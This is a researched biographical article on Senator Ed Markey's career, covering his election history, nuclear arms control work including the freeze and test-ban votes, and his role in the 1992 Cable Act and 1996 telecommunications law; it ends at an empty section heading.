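# Ed Markey's career: how arms control, technology and privacy became his issues

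## From Malden to the Senate: offices, elections and campaign stories

Edward J. Markey (born July 11, 1946) is an American Democratic politician who has represented Massachusetts in the US Senate since July 2013. Before that he spent almost 37 years in the US House of Representatives and almost four in the lower house of the Massachusetts legislature. In November 2026, at age 80, he won another six-year Senate term. Besides climate and energy, he is known for his work on nuclear arms control, communications technology and the privacy of personal data.

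The evidence for how arms control, technology and privacy became Markey's issues, and for how much of the credit claimed for him is deserved, varies in quality. Election returns are exact but contain only names and totals. The campaign stories are vivid, and many come from people who wanted him to win. Roll-call votes, which record each member's position by name, are better evidence of what he supported, while bill texts and committee papers help establish who introduced or wrote what. The returns and stories come first here because they explain how he won legislative office.

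### Malden and the Massachusetts House

Markey grew up in Malden, a city just north of Boston, where his father was a milkman. He drove an ice cream truck to help pay his way through Boston College and graduated in 1968. He earned a law degree from Boston College Law School in 1972 and served in the Army Reserve from 1968 to 1973.

Markey first ran for the state House in 1972, the year he left law school. According to *1972 State Representative Democratic Primary 16th Middlesex District*, a page in PD43+, the state's online archive of election results, he beat the incumbent, William Callahan, by 1,810 votes to 1,597. Malden split almost evenly, and most of the 213-vote margin came from the few precincts in neighboring Melrose. Two years later, in a redrawn district, he won a three-way primary with 41% of the vote.

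Markey served two terms in the state House, the second ending a little early when he left for Washington. PD43+'s *Edward J. Markey* lists state House races for him only in 1972 and 1974, and the biography issued by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also gives two terms. Some biographical accounts say he had just won a third term when a seat in Congress fell vacant in May 1976, but he could not have. State representatives serve two years, so the next election after 1974 was in the fall of 1976, and the Town of Sudbury's *State Elections* dates that year's state primary to September 14.

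### The desk in the hallway

During that second term, Massachusetts had part-time district court judges who could also appear in court as private lawyers. Markey backed a bill to end the practice, and House Speaker Thomas McGee, who opposed it, retaliated by moving Markey's desk into a hallway. When Markey ran for Congress in 1976, he turned the punishment into a slogan: "They may tell me where to sit, but nobody tells me where to ..."

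The retellings agree on that much but differ on other details. In *Ed Markey, through the mists of time*, the Massachusetts journalist Dan Kennedy repeats an account by Peter Lucas, a veteran political reporter. Lucas dates the quarrel to 1975 and says McGee also threw Markey off the Judiciary Committee, though he qualifies this with "so the story goes." A student endorsement in The Williams Record, *Vote Ed Markey* (2020), dates the episode to January 1976 and begins the slogan differently, with "The bosses may tell me where to sit." In the Winthrop Transcript, a local paper, McGee takes away Markey's office space.

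George Bachrach, a former state senator who led a political action committee supporting Markey in 2020, gives the most dramatic and most partisan account in CommonWealth Beacon's *Markey didn’t reinvent himself, he was rediscovered*. In it, Markey won the fight over the bill and returned the next day to find that he had lost his committee seat and that someone had thrown his desk into the hall during the night. Only Bachrach adds a later exchange in which McGee asks how a nice Catholic boy from Malden became such a nuisance. Markey answers that the Speaker had seated him between Barney Frank and Mel King, two leading progressives.

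All these accounts appeared at least 35 years after the event, so the desk, the lost committee seat and the overnight timing rest on memory and repetition, although the outline is plausible and nobody seems to have disputed it. The slogan is better supported. The Williams Record and Michael Jonas, in CommonWealth Beacon, both place it in a television advertisement, which was public, and Jonas, Lucas and the Winthrop Transcript give it in the same words.

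Bachrach concludes from the episode that the young man who took on McGee is the same reformer who later took on the nuclear industry, the telephone monopoly and the internet providers. This may well be right about Markey's temperament, but it does not explain his choice of subjects. The quarrel was about conflicts of interest in the courts, and a politician who liked fighting entrenched power could have gone on to banking, policing or the courts themselves.

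### The seat in Congress

Torbert Macdonald, the Democrat who had represented Malden and the surrounding suburbs since 1955, announced in April 1976 that he would retire because of poor health. He died on May 21. Twelve Democrats entered the primary to replace him, and Markey won with 22,137 votes, or 21.6%. The runner-up had 15.9%, and the next three candidates had between 12% and 14% each.

Massachusetts has no runoff, so a fifth of the primary vote effectively won Markey the heavily Democratic seat. In November he took 76.9% against 17.6% for the Republican, Richard Daly, and two independents shared most of the rest. (The state archive misspells the winner's name as "Edaward," so the race is missing from Markey's own page and appears on PD43+'s *James J Murphy*, the page of an independent candidate.) The Winthrop Transcript credits the slogan with making him stand out. It probably helped,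 but in so divided a field, a few thousand votes from any source would have done the same. The primary result also can't be read as a mandate for any policy, because almost four in five voters chose somebody else.

The timing of Macdonald's death gave Markey a small, lasting advantage in seniority. The November election filled both the last weeks of Macdonald's term and the full two-year term that followed, so Markey's service began on election day, November 2, 1976, the date given in LittleSis' online profile *Ed Markey*. Most other newcomers elected that day had to wait until January 1977. Because the House ranks its members by length of service, Markey ranked ahead of them.

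### Committees, and what Macdonald left behind

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees and their subcommittees, where members can question witnesses and amend bills before they reach the full chamber. The chair comes from the majority party, runs the panel and sets its agenda. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the panel, leads that party's side and often becomes chair when control of the chamber changes. Seniority counts heavily in filling both posts but is not the only factor.

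Macdonald had chaired the House Communications Subcommittee, which later became the Telecommunications subcommittee, since 1967. When he gave up the chair, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1976) reported, he recommended Lionel Van Deerlin of California as his successor and asked the committee's Democrats to send that name to the full party caucus for election. Van Deerlin also outranked the other likely candidate, John Murphy of New York. The industry followed the succession closely because nearly all legislation affecting broadcasters went through this subcommittee or its Senate counterpart. Macdonald's unfinished agenda included cable television, license renewals, violence on television and reform of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting, cable, telephone and wireless services.

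Markey succeeded Macdonald in the district but did not inherit the communications subcommittee chair, because committee posts do not pass to a member's successor. House Subcommittee on Communications' *The Communications Act of 1978* (1978), the record of a September 1978 hearing, still lists Van Deerlin as chairman. Macdonald's example may have drawn Markey toward the field, but the succession alone is not evidence that it did.

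Markey first led panels on the Interior Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, the parent of the Telecommunications subcommittee. He held leadership posts on energy before communications.

| Years | Chamber | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | House | Chair, Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee, Interior Committee |
| 1985–87 | House | Chair, Energy Conservation and Power Subcommittee, Energy and Commerce Committee |
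| 20 years in all, by his office's count | House | Chair or ranking member, Telecommunications subcommittee |
| 2003–09 | House | Senior member, Homeland Security Committee |
| 2007–10 | House | Chair, Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming |
| To 2013 | House | Ranking member, Natural Resources Committee |
| From 2013 | Senate | Member, Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee |
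| From 2025 | Senate | Ranking member, Small Business Committee |

Markey's long stretch on the Telecommunications subcommittee matters most for the communications and privacy laws, because it gave him a senior voice whenever the House rewrote them. That does not mean he wrote the text. Every bill has a sponsor, who formally introduces it, and usually several cosponsors, who add their names. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 9630* (1976), a White House budget memorandum from June of that year, listed the sponsor of an educational broadcasting bill as Macdonald "and 7 others." Staff, other members and the Senate may all write parts of a bill, and "author" has no fixed meaning in Congress. The biography from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses "author," "co-author," "principal author" and "House author" for different laws. Each of these claims has to be checked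 against the papers for the law in question.

### From the House to the Senate

In 1984, Markey entered the race for the Senate seat that Paul Tsongas was giving up, then withdrew and ran for reelection to the House. He won the Democratic primary with 53.9%, against 40.5% for his nearest rival, while three others split the rest. This was by far the closest renomination of his House career; in his other two contested primaries, in 1980 and 2002, he took about 85%. His rivals had probably planned for an open seat, and his attempt to leave it made him easier to attack. In November he again won comfortably, with 71.4%.

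After that he won re-election easily. His lowest share in any general election for the House was 62.1%, in 1992, when he faced both a Republican and an independent, and in several years the Republicans ran no candidate. Such safe elections are poor evidence of what voters thought about nuclear testing or telephone competition. But Markey's standing on these subjects owes a good deal to his safe seat, because members who face close races every two years rarely last long enough to lead a subcommittee for two decades.

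He gave up his seniority in 2013 for the Senate seat John Kerry left to become President Obama's secretary of state. Markey beat fellow congressman Stephen Lynch in the primary, then beat Republican Gabriel Gomez by 54.8% to 44.6% in the special election on June 25. Fewer than 1.2 million people voted, a little over half as many as in November 2014, when he won a full term with 61.9% of the vote.

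The 2020 primary was harder, and it changed how people saw Markey. His opponent, Joe Kennedy III, was a congressman 34 years younger who belonged to the state's most famous political family and had the endorsement of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Markey had the support of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner on the Green New Deal, and a large following of young climate activists. He won with a little over 55% of the vote. Bachrach told the story of the desk in response to pundits who wondered whether Markey had reinvented himself. In November, Markey beat the Republican, Kevin O'Connor, by 66.2% to 33.0%.

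### The age question in 2026

Six years later another younger congressman, Seth Moulton, challenged Markey. Moulton, a 47-year-old Iraq War veteran, presented his campaign as a call for "a new generation of leaders," a phrase that opens ABC News' *Generational divide at forefront in New England Democratic primaries* (2026). Markey would be 86 at the end of another term, and Moulton argued that Massachusetts could settle for the status quo or demand better.

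Moulton's strongest attack came from a debate in which Markey was asked whether he used AI tools such as Claude or ChatGPT in his work. Markey replied that he used "whatever is inside of my iPhone or my iPad" and did not know which companies those were (Associated Press, *Moulton says Sen. Markey, 80, is too old for another term*, ABC News, 2026). The answer was awkward for a senator with a long record in technology policy. Moulton said that someone who confused Siri with Claude had "no hope of regulating these issues effectively" (atomtabloid, *GRANDPA’S GOT GAME*, NJTODAY.NET, 2026).

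Markey answered, "It's not about your age, it's about the age of your ideas," in a remark to Politico repeated by Lee (2026) in *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*. Some of his young supporters made a better case. Matt Kelly, president of the College Democrats at UMass Lowell, conceded to the AP that the debate answer was poor, but cared more about whether Markey knew how to govern the technology than whether he used it. Kelly pointed to Markey's push for tighter regulation of data centers while Lowell residents were fighting over a proposed one. Others saw Markey's long career as an advantage because they could check his promises against his record. Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully answer Moulton's, since a legislator who is unfamiliar with a product depends more heavily on staff to judge how it works.

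Voters were less divided than commentators. With about 96% of ballots counted after the September 1 primary, Markey led by 64.9% to 35.1%. His lead was much narrower, 52% to 38%, in a Suffolk University/Boston Globe poll that atomtabloid cited. Nearly half of the poll's respondents said his age made no difference to them. Smith and Wolman (2026), in *Markey rolls to victory*, took the result of the primary as a sign that voters saw him as the "unalloyed progressive" in the race.

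That reading fits the campaign, in which Markey stressed his progressive record and attacked Moulton's 2024 comments about transgender athletes. It also limits what anyone can infer about arms control or privacy. The vote total doesn't distinguish voters who liked Markey's technology bills from those who liked his climate politics, distrusted Moulton or preferred experience. But the margin makes it hard to argue that the AI answer seriously hurt him.

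On November 3, Markey beat the Republican nominee, John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine (WAMC, *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid*, 2026). He has said this would be his last run for office (NewsRadio 560 WHYN, *Markey Beats Deaton To Return To US Senate*, 2026).

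## Nuclear arms control: what the recorded votes show

In March 1982 Markey, then 35 and in his third full term in the House, joined Silvio Conte, a Massachusetts Republican, in introducing a resolution for a nuclear freeze. Senators Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced the same proposal in the Senate. The National Archives holds the Senate version, *Senate Joint Resolution 163, Nuclear Freeze Amendment, March 10, 1982*.

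The resolution called for the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads, missiles and other delivery systems. Both countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to verify that the other had. They would then reduce their arsenals by an agreed percentage each year. The resolution was non-binding, so Reagan could have ignored it even if it had passed both chambers.

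*Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982), by the Federation of American Scientists, which had endorsed the resolution, explains how this might have worked. Each side would choose which weapons to scrap, presumably starting with those most exposed to attack. The hard part was checking compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but can't see inside factories. Critics such as the columnist George Will argued that nobody could verify a halt in production without inspectors on the ground. The federation largely conceded the need for inspections. It added that a cheat who wanted a useful new weapon would have to hide its production, testing and deployment, which is harder than hiding one of them.

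### Whose movement was it?

The idea of a nuclear freeze predated 1982. Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and aircraft in 1964, and in 1970 the Senate voted 73 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of strategic weapons. The popular campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a Massachusetts defense researcher who wrote a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. *Simple And Compelling*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from March 1982, describes the resolutions in Congress as the result of two years' work by the Boston-based Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Randy Kehler, the campaign's national coordinator, said it was by then active in 43 states and had the support of 250 town meetings.

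The history doesn't support Senator Markey's office in calling him "the leader of the national Nuclear Freeze movement" or, more recently, "a founder" of it. Forsberg and Kehler were building the movement well before Markey introduced any freeze measure, and the Federation of American Scientists credited Kennedy and Hatfield with turning it into legislation. Council for a Livable World is an arms control group that has backed all his Senate campaigns, but its page *Ed Markey for Senate (D-MA)* stays closer to the evidence, calling him one of the movement's leading champions in Congress. At a forum Kennedy held that March, Markey himself described the movement as something outside Congress that was "telling our leaders to get off Fantasy Island."

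### The argument over who was ahead

President Reagan objected that a freeze "legitimatizes a position of great advantage for the Soviet Union." His arms negotiator Edward Rowny said the Soviets would have no reason to cut their forces to equal levels if the United States had already agreed to stop building. Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the Soviets had a six-to-one advantage in land-based missiles in Europe.

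Supporters replied that the two countries were already roughly equal, because each could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. The Soviets had bigger land-based missiles, but by the federation's count the United States had about 9,000 warheads to their 7,000, as well as better bombers and submarines that were harder to find. The disagreement was partly about what to measure. The Soviet lead in large missiles was worrying if the measure was the power to destroy missiles in their silos, but much less so if it was the ability to retaliate.

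Rowny's point about bargaining was stronger, and later events offer it some support. The United States deployed new intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which a freeze would have stopped, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles of that range. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power by then, so it is hard to say how much the deployment achieved.

### The freeze on the House floor

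In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favor. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* describes the committee as the first congressional body to approve a freeze over Reagan's opposition. The text that went to the floor, H.J.Res. 521, also called for approval of SALT II, the unratified 1979 treaty limiting strategic weapons. Its sponsor was the committee's chairman, Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin, not Markey.

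On August 5, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute amendment to replace the resolution's entire text. It dropped the immediate freeze and backed Reagan's approach of negotiating reductions first and freezing forces only once they were equal and much smaller. *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, an entry in Voteview's database of roll-call votes, gives the result as 204 to 202. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. Its official title still called for a "mutual and verifiable freeze," so anyone who searches the record by title may think Markey's side won this vote.

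The November elections brought 26 more Democrats into the House, and in 1983 Zablocki tried again with H.J.Res. 13. In March, NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that in early votes the House had voted 215 to 209 against letting Reagan choose between the freeze and his own plan, and 226 to 195 against exempting his new weapons from the freeze. Samuel Stratton, the Democrat who proposed the exemption, warned that without it the freeze would cripple the American deterrent within a few years. Markey told Reagan's supporters that they were welcome to want the MX missile and other first-strike weapons, but said, "We don't want to build them."

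The House passed the resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, after members had debated it for 42 hours and amended it heavily. The most important amendment, which Reagan credited to the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, would cancel a freeze if reductions did not follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time," which the negotiators would set. Others allowed both countries to replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type and left submarines out of the freeze. Until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could keep modernizing and deploying its weapons. Stratton had lost his exemption in March, but the final text gave him much of what he wanted while the talks lasted.

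Both sides claimed to have won. Democrats had passed a freeze resolution by 129 votes over Reagan's opposition, but the Republican leader, Bob Michel, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*, a report for the magazine Illinois Issues, concluded that the final text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor completely repudiated it. In a 1983 statement held by the Reagan Library, Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but called the rest "so internally inconsistent that interpretation is difficult." His criticism of the wording had some merit, but the resolution's passage was still a political defeat for him, since he had won the vote on the substitute nine months earlier.

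The Senate never passed the freeze. On October 31, 1983, Kennedy offered it as an amendment to H.J.Res. 308, a measure to raise the federal debt limit. Robert Dole of Kansas moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote. The motion passed 58 to 40, according to Voteview.

Markey later introduced freeze bills of his own, one for a mutual moratorium in May 1984 and a much tougher one, H.R. 3100, in July 1985, with about 90 cosponsors. CIA's *Verification Issues on Strategic and Conventional Weapon Systems* (1986), an internal memorandum, includes most of the 1985 bill's text as an attachment. If the Soviets agreed to stop too, the bill would have cut off money for testing and deploying most nuclear weapons within 30 days and for producing them after a year. The president could ask Congress to restore the money by certifying that the Soviets were not showing the same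 restraint, or that the cutoff was seriously damaging national security. The 1985 bill is better evidence of what Markey wanted than the 1983 resolution, because he introduced it himself and it would have had legal force. The memorandum predicted that a House Armed Services panel would report against it and two related bills, and that the sponsors would try again with amendments to the defense bill.

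### The 1986 vote on nuclear testing

The House did vote on nuclear testing that summer, but Senator Markey's office has described the result inaccurately in almost every respect: "His amendment to ban all underground nuclear testing passed in 1986."

On August 8, 1986, the House voted 234 to 155 for an amendment to the annual defense bill that would limit nuclear testing. Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726* names the sponsor as Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Test Ban* adds Richard Gephardt and Patricia Schroeder and does not mention Markey. The amendment would stop only tests above one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, and only if the Soviets stopped testing as well and both countries accepted monitoring. The ban would last a year according to Voteview, or nine months according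 to the League.

govinfo's *MARKEY, EDWARD J. (a Representative from Massachusetts)*, his entry in the 1986 index to the Congressional Record, points the same way. It lists amendments he offered to an energy spending bill and a securities bill, but none to the defense bill. The index for 1984 does list defense amendments under his name, so this is probably not just a gap in the indexing. When Republicans tried a week later to strip the test ban from the bill, they too called it the Aspin amendment. They lost, 163 to 247.

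Markey was active in the campaign against nuclear testing. He spoke on the test ban on the day of the vote and had cosponsored a separate test-ban bill. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a hostile account from the Heritage Foundation, confirms that he also introduced H.J.Res. 3 with Berkley Bedell and Jim Leach of Iowa in January 1985. That non-binding resolution urged Reagan to resume talks on a complete test ban and asked the Senate to ratify two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The House adopted it by 268 to 148 in February 1986, according to *The House* in the Los Angeles Times.

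His office's account has since moved closer to the record. In *Following interview, DOE Secretary Wright backtracked Trump’s statements on nuclear testing* (2025), Senator Markey's office says that he "co-authored" the 1986 amendment, that it passed the House, and that it covered tests above one kiloton if the Soviets observed similar limits. All of this checks out except "co-authored," which is possible but unproven.

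The ban never became law. Reagan argued that it would end the tests needed to keep American weapons safe and reliable, and recalled that the Soviets had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a huge series of explosions. Jim Wright of Texas, the House majority leader, thought the risk worth taking. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and was now offering to admit American monitors. In a speech quoted by the Texas Observer (1986), Wright said the way to find out whether Gorbachev meant it was "to call their hand."

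In October, on the eve of Reagan's summit with Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House negotiators gave up the ban. In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve the two 1970s treaties and, once they were ratified, to propose talks on limiting and ultimately ending tests. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan's military budget cut* reported the exchange. The House approved the final defense bill by 283 to 128. Markey was among the members appointed to negotiate it, although such appointments often cover only a few provisions.

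Congress dropped the one-kiloton ban again in 1987, and the House voted for it once more in 1988, by 214 to 186, with Markey speaking in favor. Congress did not approve a phase-out of American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, in a text that came from the Senate. Markey's office now says the 1986 vote "laid a vital foundation" for the halt. The repeated House votes probably helped keep the idea alive, but the end of the Cold War surely mattered more. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. When President Trump called for new tests in October 2025, Markey introduced a bill to deny him the money.

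### The radiation experiments

Markey's best claim to original work on nuclear issues in 1986 is an investigation of government-sponsored radiation experiments on people from the 1940s to the 1970s. That November, the staff of the House energy subcommittee he chaired published a report on them, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*. It used Energy Department records to describe 31 experiments on almost 700 people. Doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and researchers had irradiated the testicles of prisoners in Oregon and Washington State.

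The 1986 report made little impression until 1993, when Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune identified some of the plutonium patients by name. President Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which had far better access to government files. Its final report, in October 1995, supported the 1986 report on the worst cases, confirming that researchers had injected 18 people with plutonium and describing the prison experiments in detail. It also found that the practice was much more widespread than Markey's staff could have known, with nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most of these used small amounts of radioactive tracer that were unlikely to have harmed anyone.

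### Who, or what, can launch

Markey's more recent nuclear bills deal with the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking anyone. With Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, Markey has repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized one. The president could still order retaliation for a nuclear attack without Congress's approval. Opponents of such limits argue that uncertainty about American first use helps deter attacks on allies, while supporters think no one person should be able to start a nuclear war. Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and Markey was still urging Congress to pass it that fall in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but it has not become law.

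In April 2023 Markey, Lieu, Don Beyer of Virginia and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Like the freeze bill of 1985, it withholds money. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* gives its official purpose as prohibiting federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "that is not subject to meaningful human control." The House version had 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors.

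The Pentagon already had such a rule. Executive Gov (2023) noted that the bill was meant to write into law the department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As written, that policy is broader than the bill's stated purpose because it also covers the information a president receives. A system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could contribute to a disaster even if a person gave the order to fire.

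Thalen asked in *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke* whether the bill was a necessary safeguard, unrealistic paranoia or "an exercise in futility." The charge of paranoia is weak, because the Pentagon had considered the danger serious enough to write a policy on it. The best reason to pass a law as well is permanence, since a new administration can rewrite a posture review by itself but needs Congress to repeal a law. The charge of futility is harder to dismiss, because no American law can bind Russia or China.

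The 2023 bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2026, Markey and Lieu asked Trump to seek a promise from Xi Jinping that humans would keep control of Chinese launch decisions, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They told Trump that the United States already followed this principle.

Congress has meanwhile taken up the wider question of AI in weapons, with another senator in the lead. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in June 2026 (*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, was still pressing Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final bill.

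## Communications and privacy laws: what he wrote and what they did

Markey chaired the Telecommunications subcommittee from 1987 to 1995, then became its ranking member when Republicans took the House. As he prepared to seek the chair again, Rep. Edward Markey's office (2006) called him "the author and co-author of numerous landmark telecommunications laws," including the Cable Act of 1992 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. These laws took effect, unlike the freeze resolutions, so their results matter as well as his role in writing them.

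### The cable monopoly

In 1984 Congress freed most cable companies from price controls, expecting competition from broadcasters and satellites to keep prices down. That competition didn't arrive. A second cable network was very expensive to build, and many local governments had promised the first company that they would not license another. Markey wrote in *Cable Television Regulation* (1993) that almost 99% of the country had only one cable operator.

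According to the findings in U.S. Congress' *Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992* (1992), average monthly rates rose 29% after deregulation took effect at the end of 1986, almost three times as fast as consumer prices. The industry's best defense, found in the same findings, is that the average number of basic channels rose from about 24 to 30, so the price per channel barely changed. But customers who didn't want six more channels usually had no other company to turn to.

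Comparisons between towns were better evidence of monopoly pricing. In the House debate, Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana Democrat, cited FCC figures showing that rates in the few communities with competing cable companies were 25% lower in 1989 and 34% lower in 1990 (Congressional Record, 1992). Those towns may have differed in other ways, but Markey cited a Justice Department estimate that the companies' market power accounted for up to half of the increase in basic rates since deregulation.

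Cable companies also owned many of the channels, and could refuse to sell them to a satellite company or charge it far more than they charged cable systems. Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat, told the House that the parent companies of cable operators owned seven of the ten leading programming services, and that owners of home satellite dishes often faced a fivefold markup. Bill Richardson, a New Mexico Democrat, replied that rivals could already buy nearly every major channel and that the dispute was really about wholesale prices.

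### Who wrote the Cable Act?

Markey introduced the House cable bill, H.R. 4850, in April 1992, according to govinfo's index for that year. The Christian Science Monitor's *House Approves Bill to Clamp Price Restraints on Cable TV* (1992) said he "wrote the House bill." Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a common text, which became law as the Senate's S. 12, sponsored by John Danforth, a Missouri Republican. Markey was therefore one of the law's main authors, and in 1993 he called himself "a principal author."

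On July 23 Tauzin offered the most important rule on competition, an amendment to make cable-owned channels available to satellite companies and other rivals on fair terms. Thomas Manton, a New York Democrat, proposed a weaker version that would have forbidden refusals to sell only when they "unreasonably" restrained competition. It would also have allowed more exclusive contracts and left cable companies freer to charge some rivals higher prices.

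Manton said his text was virtually identical to a provision in H.R. 1303, a bill Markey had introduced earlier in that Congress. Tauzin's allies denied this, and Claude Harris of Alabama called Manton's text a "weakened version" of Markey's. But Markey now backed Tauzin's stronger rule, which put him at odds with John Dingell of Michigan, the chairman of the full committee, who warned that Tauzin's amendment would bring a veto.

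The opponents' best argument, made by Richardson, was that investors would take fewer risks on new channels if the government could force a successful one to sell to everyone. He said a cable operator had financed Black Entertainment Television when nobody else would. Tauzin answered that the FCC could still permit exclusive contracts that didn't kill competition. Markey pointed out that Congress had helped cable in the same way in the 1970s, by giving it broadcasters' signals free. He told the House that satellite companies would soon sell a dish small enough to sit "between the petunias," and that by 2000 competition would make further price regulation unnecessary.

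The House rejected Manton's version and adopted Tauzin's by 338 to 68. It then passed the bill by 340 to 73, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 729* (1992).

### The veto and the results

The final law also brought back price regulation wherever a cable system lacked effective competition. Local authorities would regulate the basic package under FCC rules that aimed to keep its price no higher than competition would have produced. The FCC would deal with unreasonable prices for most other channels.

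President Bush vetoed the bill on October 3, warning in *Veto—S. 12* (1992) that "cable television rates will go up." His administration had argued that regulation would cost operators as much as $1 billion a year, and that Congress should instead let telephone companies sell television. Two days later the Senate overrode the veto by 74 to 25 and the House by 308 to 114. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that this was Congress's first override of a Bush veto, and it remained the only one.

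Bush's warning was partly right. In December 1993 Markey conceded that the FCC's pricing formula appeared to allow increases for about a third of subscribers, which he said Congress had never intended. The FCC expected consumers to save at least $1 billion overall, and the industry's own estimate was nearly twice that, but Markey thought the companies' monopoly profits might have been two to three times those estimates. He blamed the FCC, but Congress deserved some of the blame too, since the law gave the agency 180 days to write a formula that accounted for seven factors, including operators' costs and a "reasonable profit."

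The rule on selling channels has a better record. Satellite television with small dishes reached the market in 1994, which Markey credited "in no small measure" to the law. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Amil Petrin estimated that cable prices would have been about 15% higher without satellite competition (*The Consumer Gains from Direct Broadcast Satellites and the Competition with Cable TV*, 2004). Their estimate measures the effect of the satellite companies, not of the law, and some of those companies might have obtained popular channels without the law. Still, a satellite service without those channels would have been a much weaker competitor.

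### From spectrum auctions to H.R. 3636

Before 1993 the FCC awarded licenses to use the airwaves by lottery or through hearings where applicants argued over who deserved them. That year's budget law let the agency auction them. Markey's subcommittee worked on the House proposal, but the change passed as part of a large budget bill, so his own contribution is hard to isolate. The auctions have since raised billions of dollars, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), a memorandum by the committee's Republican staff.

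In November 1993, Markey introduced his own plan for the industry, H.R. 3636, with Jack Fields of Texas, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and 11 other members of the panel. The subcommittee heard 53 witnesses and approved the bill unanimously in March 1994. By then it had grown from 39 pages to 68, according to the digital rights group EFF (1994). Markey called it "the most significant change in communications policy in 60 years" (House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance, *Markey Panel Clears Information Superhighway Legislation*, 1994).

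The bill would have required local telephone companies to connect competitors to their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. In return, telephone companies could have sold television, but they generally could not have bought the cable company in their own area, because Markey wanted two competing wires into each home rather than the one a merger would have left.

The House passed the bill on June 28, 1994, by 423 to 4, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 887* (1994). It also passed a companion bill on the regional telephone companies that day, but neither became law. Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, abandoned the Senate's version in September after Republican leader Bob Dole demanded major changes.

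### What survived in 1996

Republicans won the House that November, and Fields took over the subcommittee. The Republican Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act that President Clinton signed in February 1996, but the law kept much of H.R. 3636.

| Subject | H.R. 3636 (1994) | Telecommunications Act of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Local telephone service | Companies must connect rivals to their networks | The same, and they must lease parts of their networks to rivals |
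| Television from telephone companies | Allowed, through a separate affiliate | Allowed |
| Schools and libraries | FCC to promote advanced services by 2000 | Discounted services |
| Ownership of radio and TV stations | FCC to review the limits | Congress raised or removed several limits |

The discounts for schools and libraries became known as E-Rate. The FCC pays for them from the Universal Service Fund, which also supports rural and low-income customers. Telephone companies contribute a share of their revenue from interstate and international voice calls, and usually pass the cost on to customers. The share rose as voice revenue shrank, reaching 37.6% by early 2026. The Supreme Court upheld the fund in 2025.

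Markey can fairly claim to have promoted the idea early, since his 1994 bill had a section on connecting schools and libraries. But that section directed the FCC to write rules and didn't specify a discount. The discount in the 1996 Act came largely from a Senate provision by Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, and two colleagues. In 2006, Markey's office described him as author or co-author of the E-Rate provisions, which is defensible only if "co-author" is understood broadly.

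He has a stronger claim to the V-chip, a circuit in a television set that reads a rating sent with each program and blocks programs rated above a level that parents choose. Markey championed it in the House and won a vote to add it to the bill in August 1995, though the idea also had supporters in the Senate. The 1996 Act required manufacturers to build it into new sets. It could help only if broadcasters rated their programs accurately and parents turned it on.

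### The charge of consolidation

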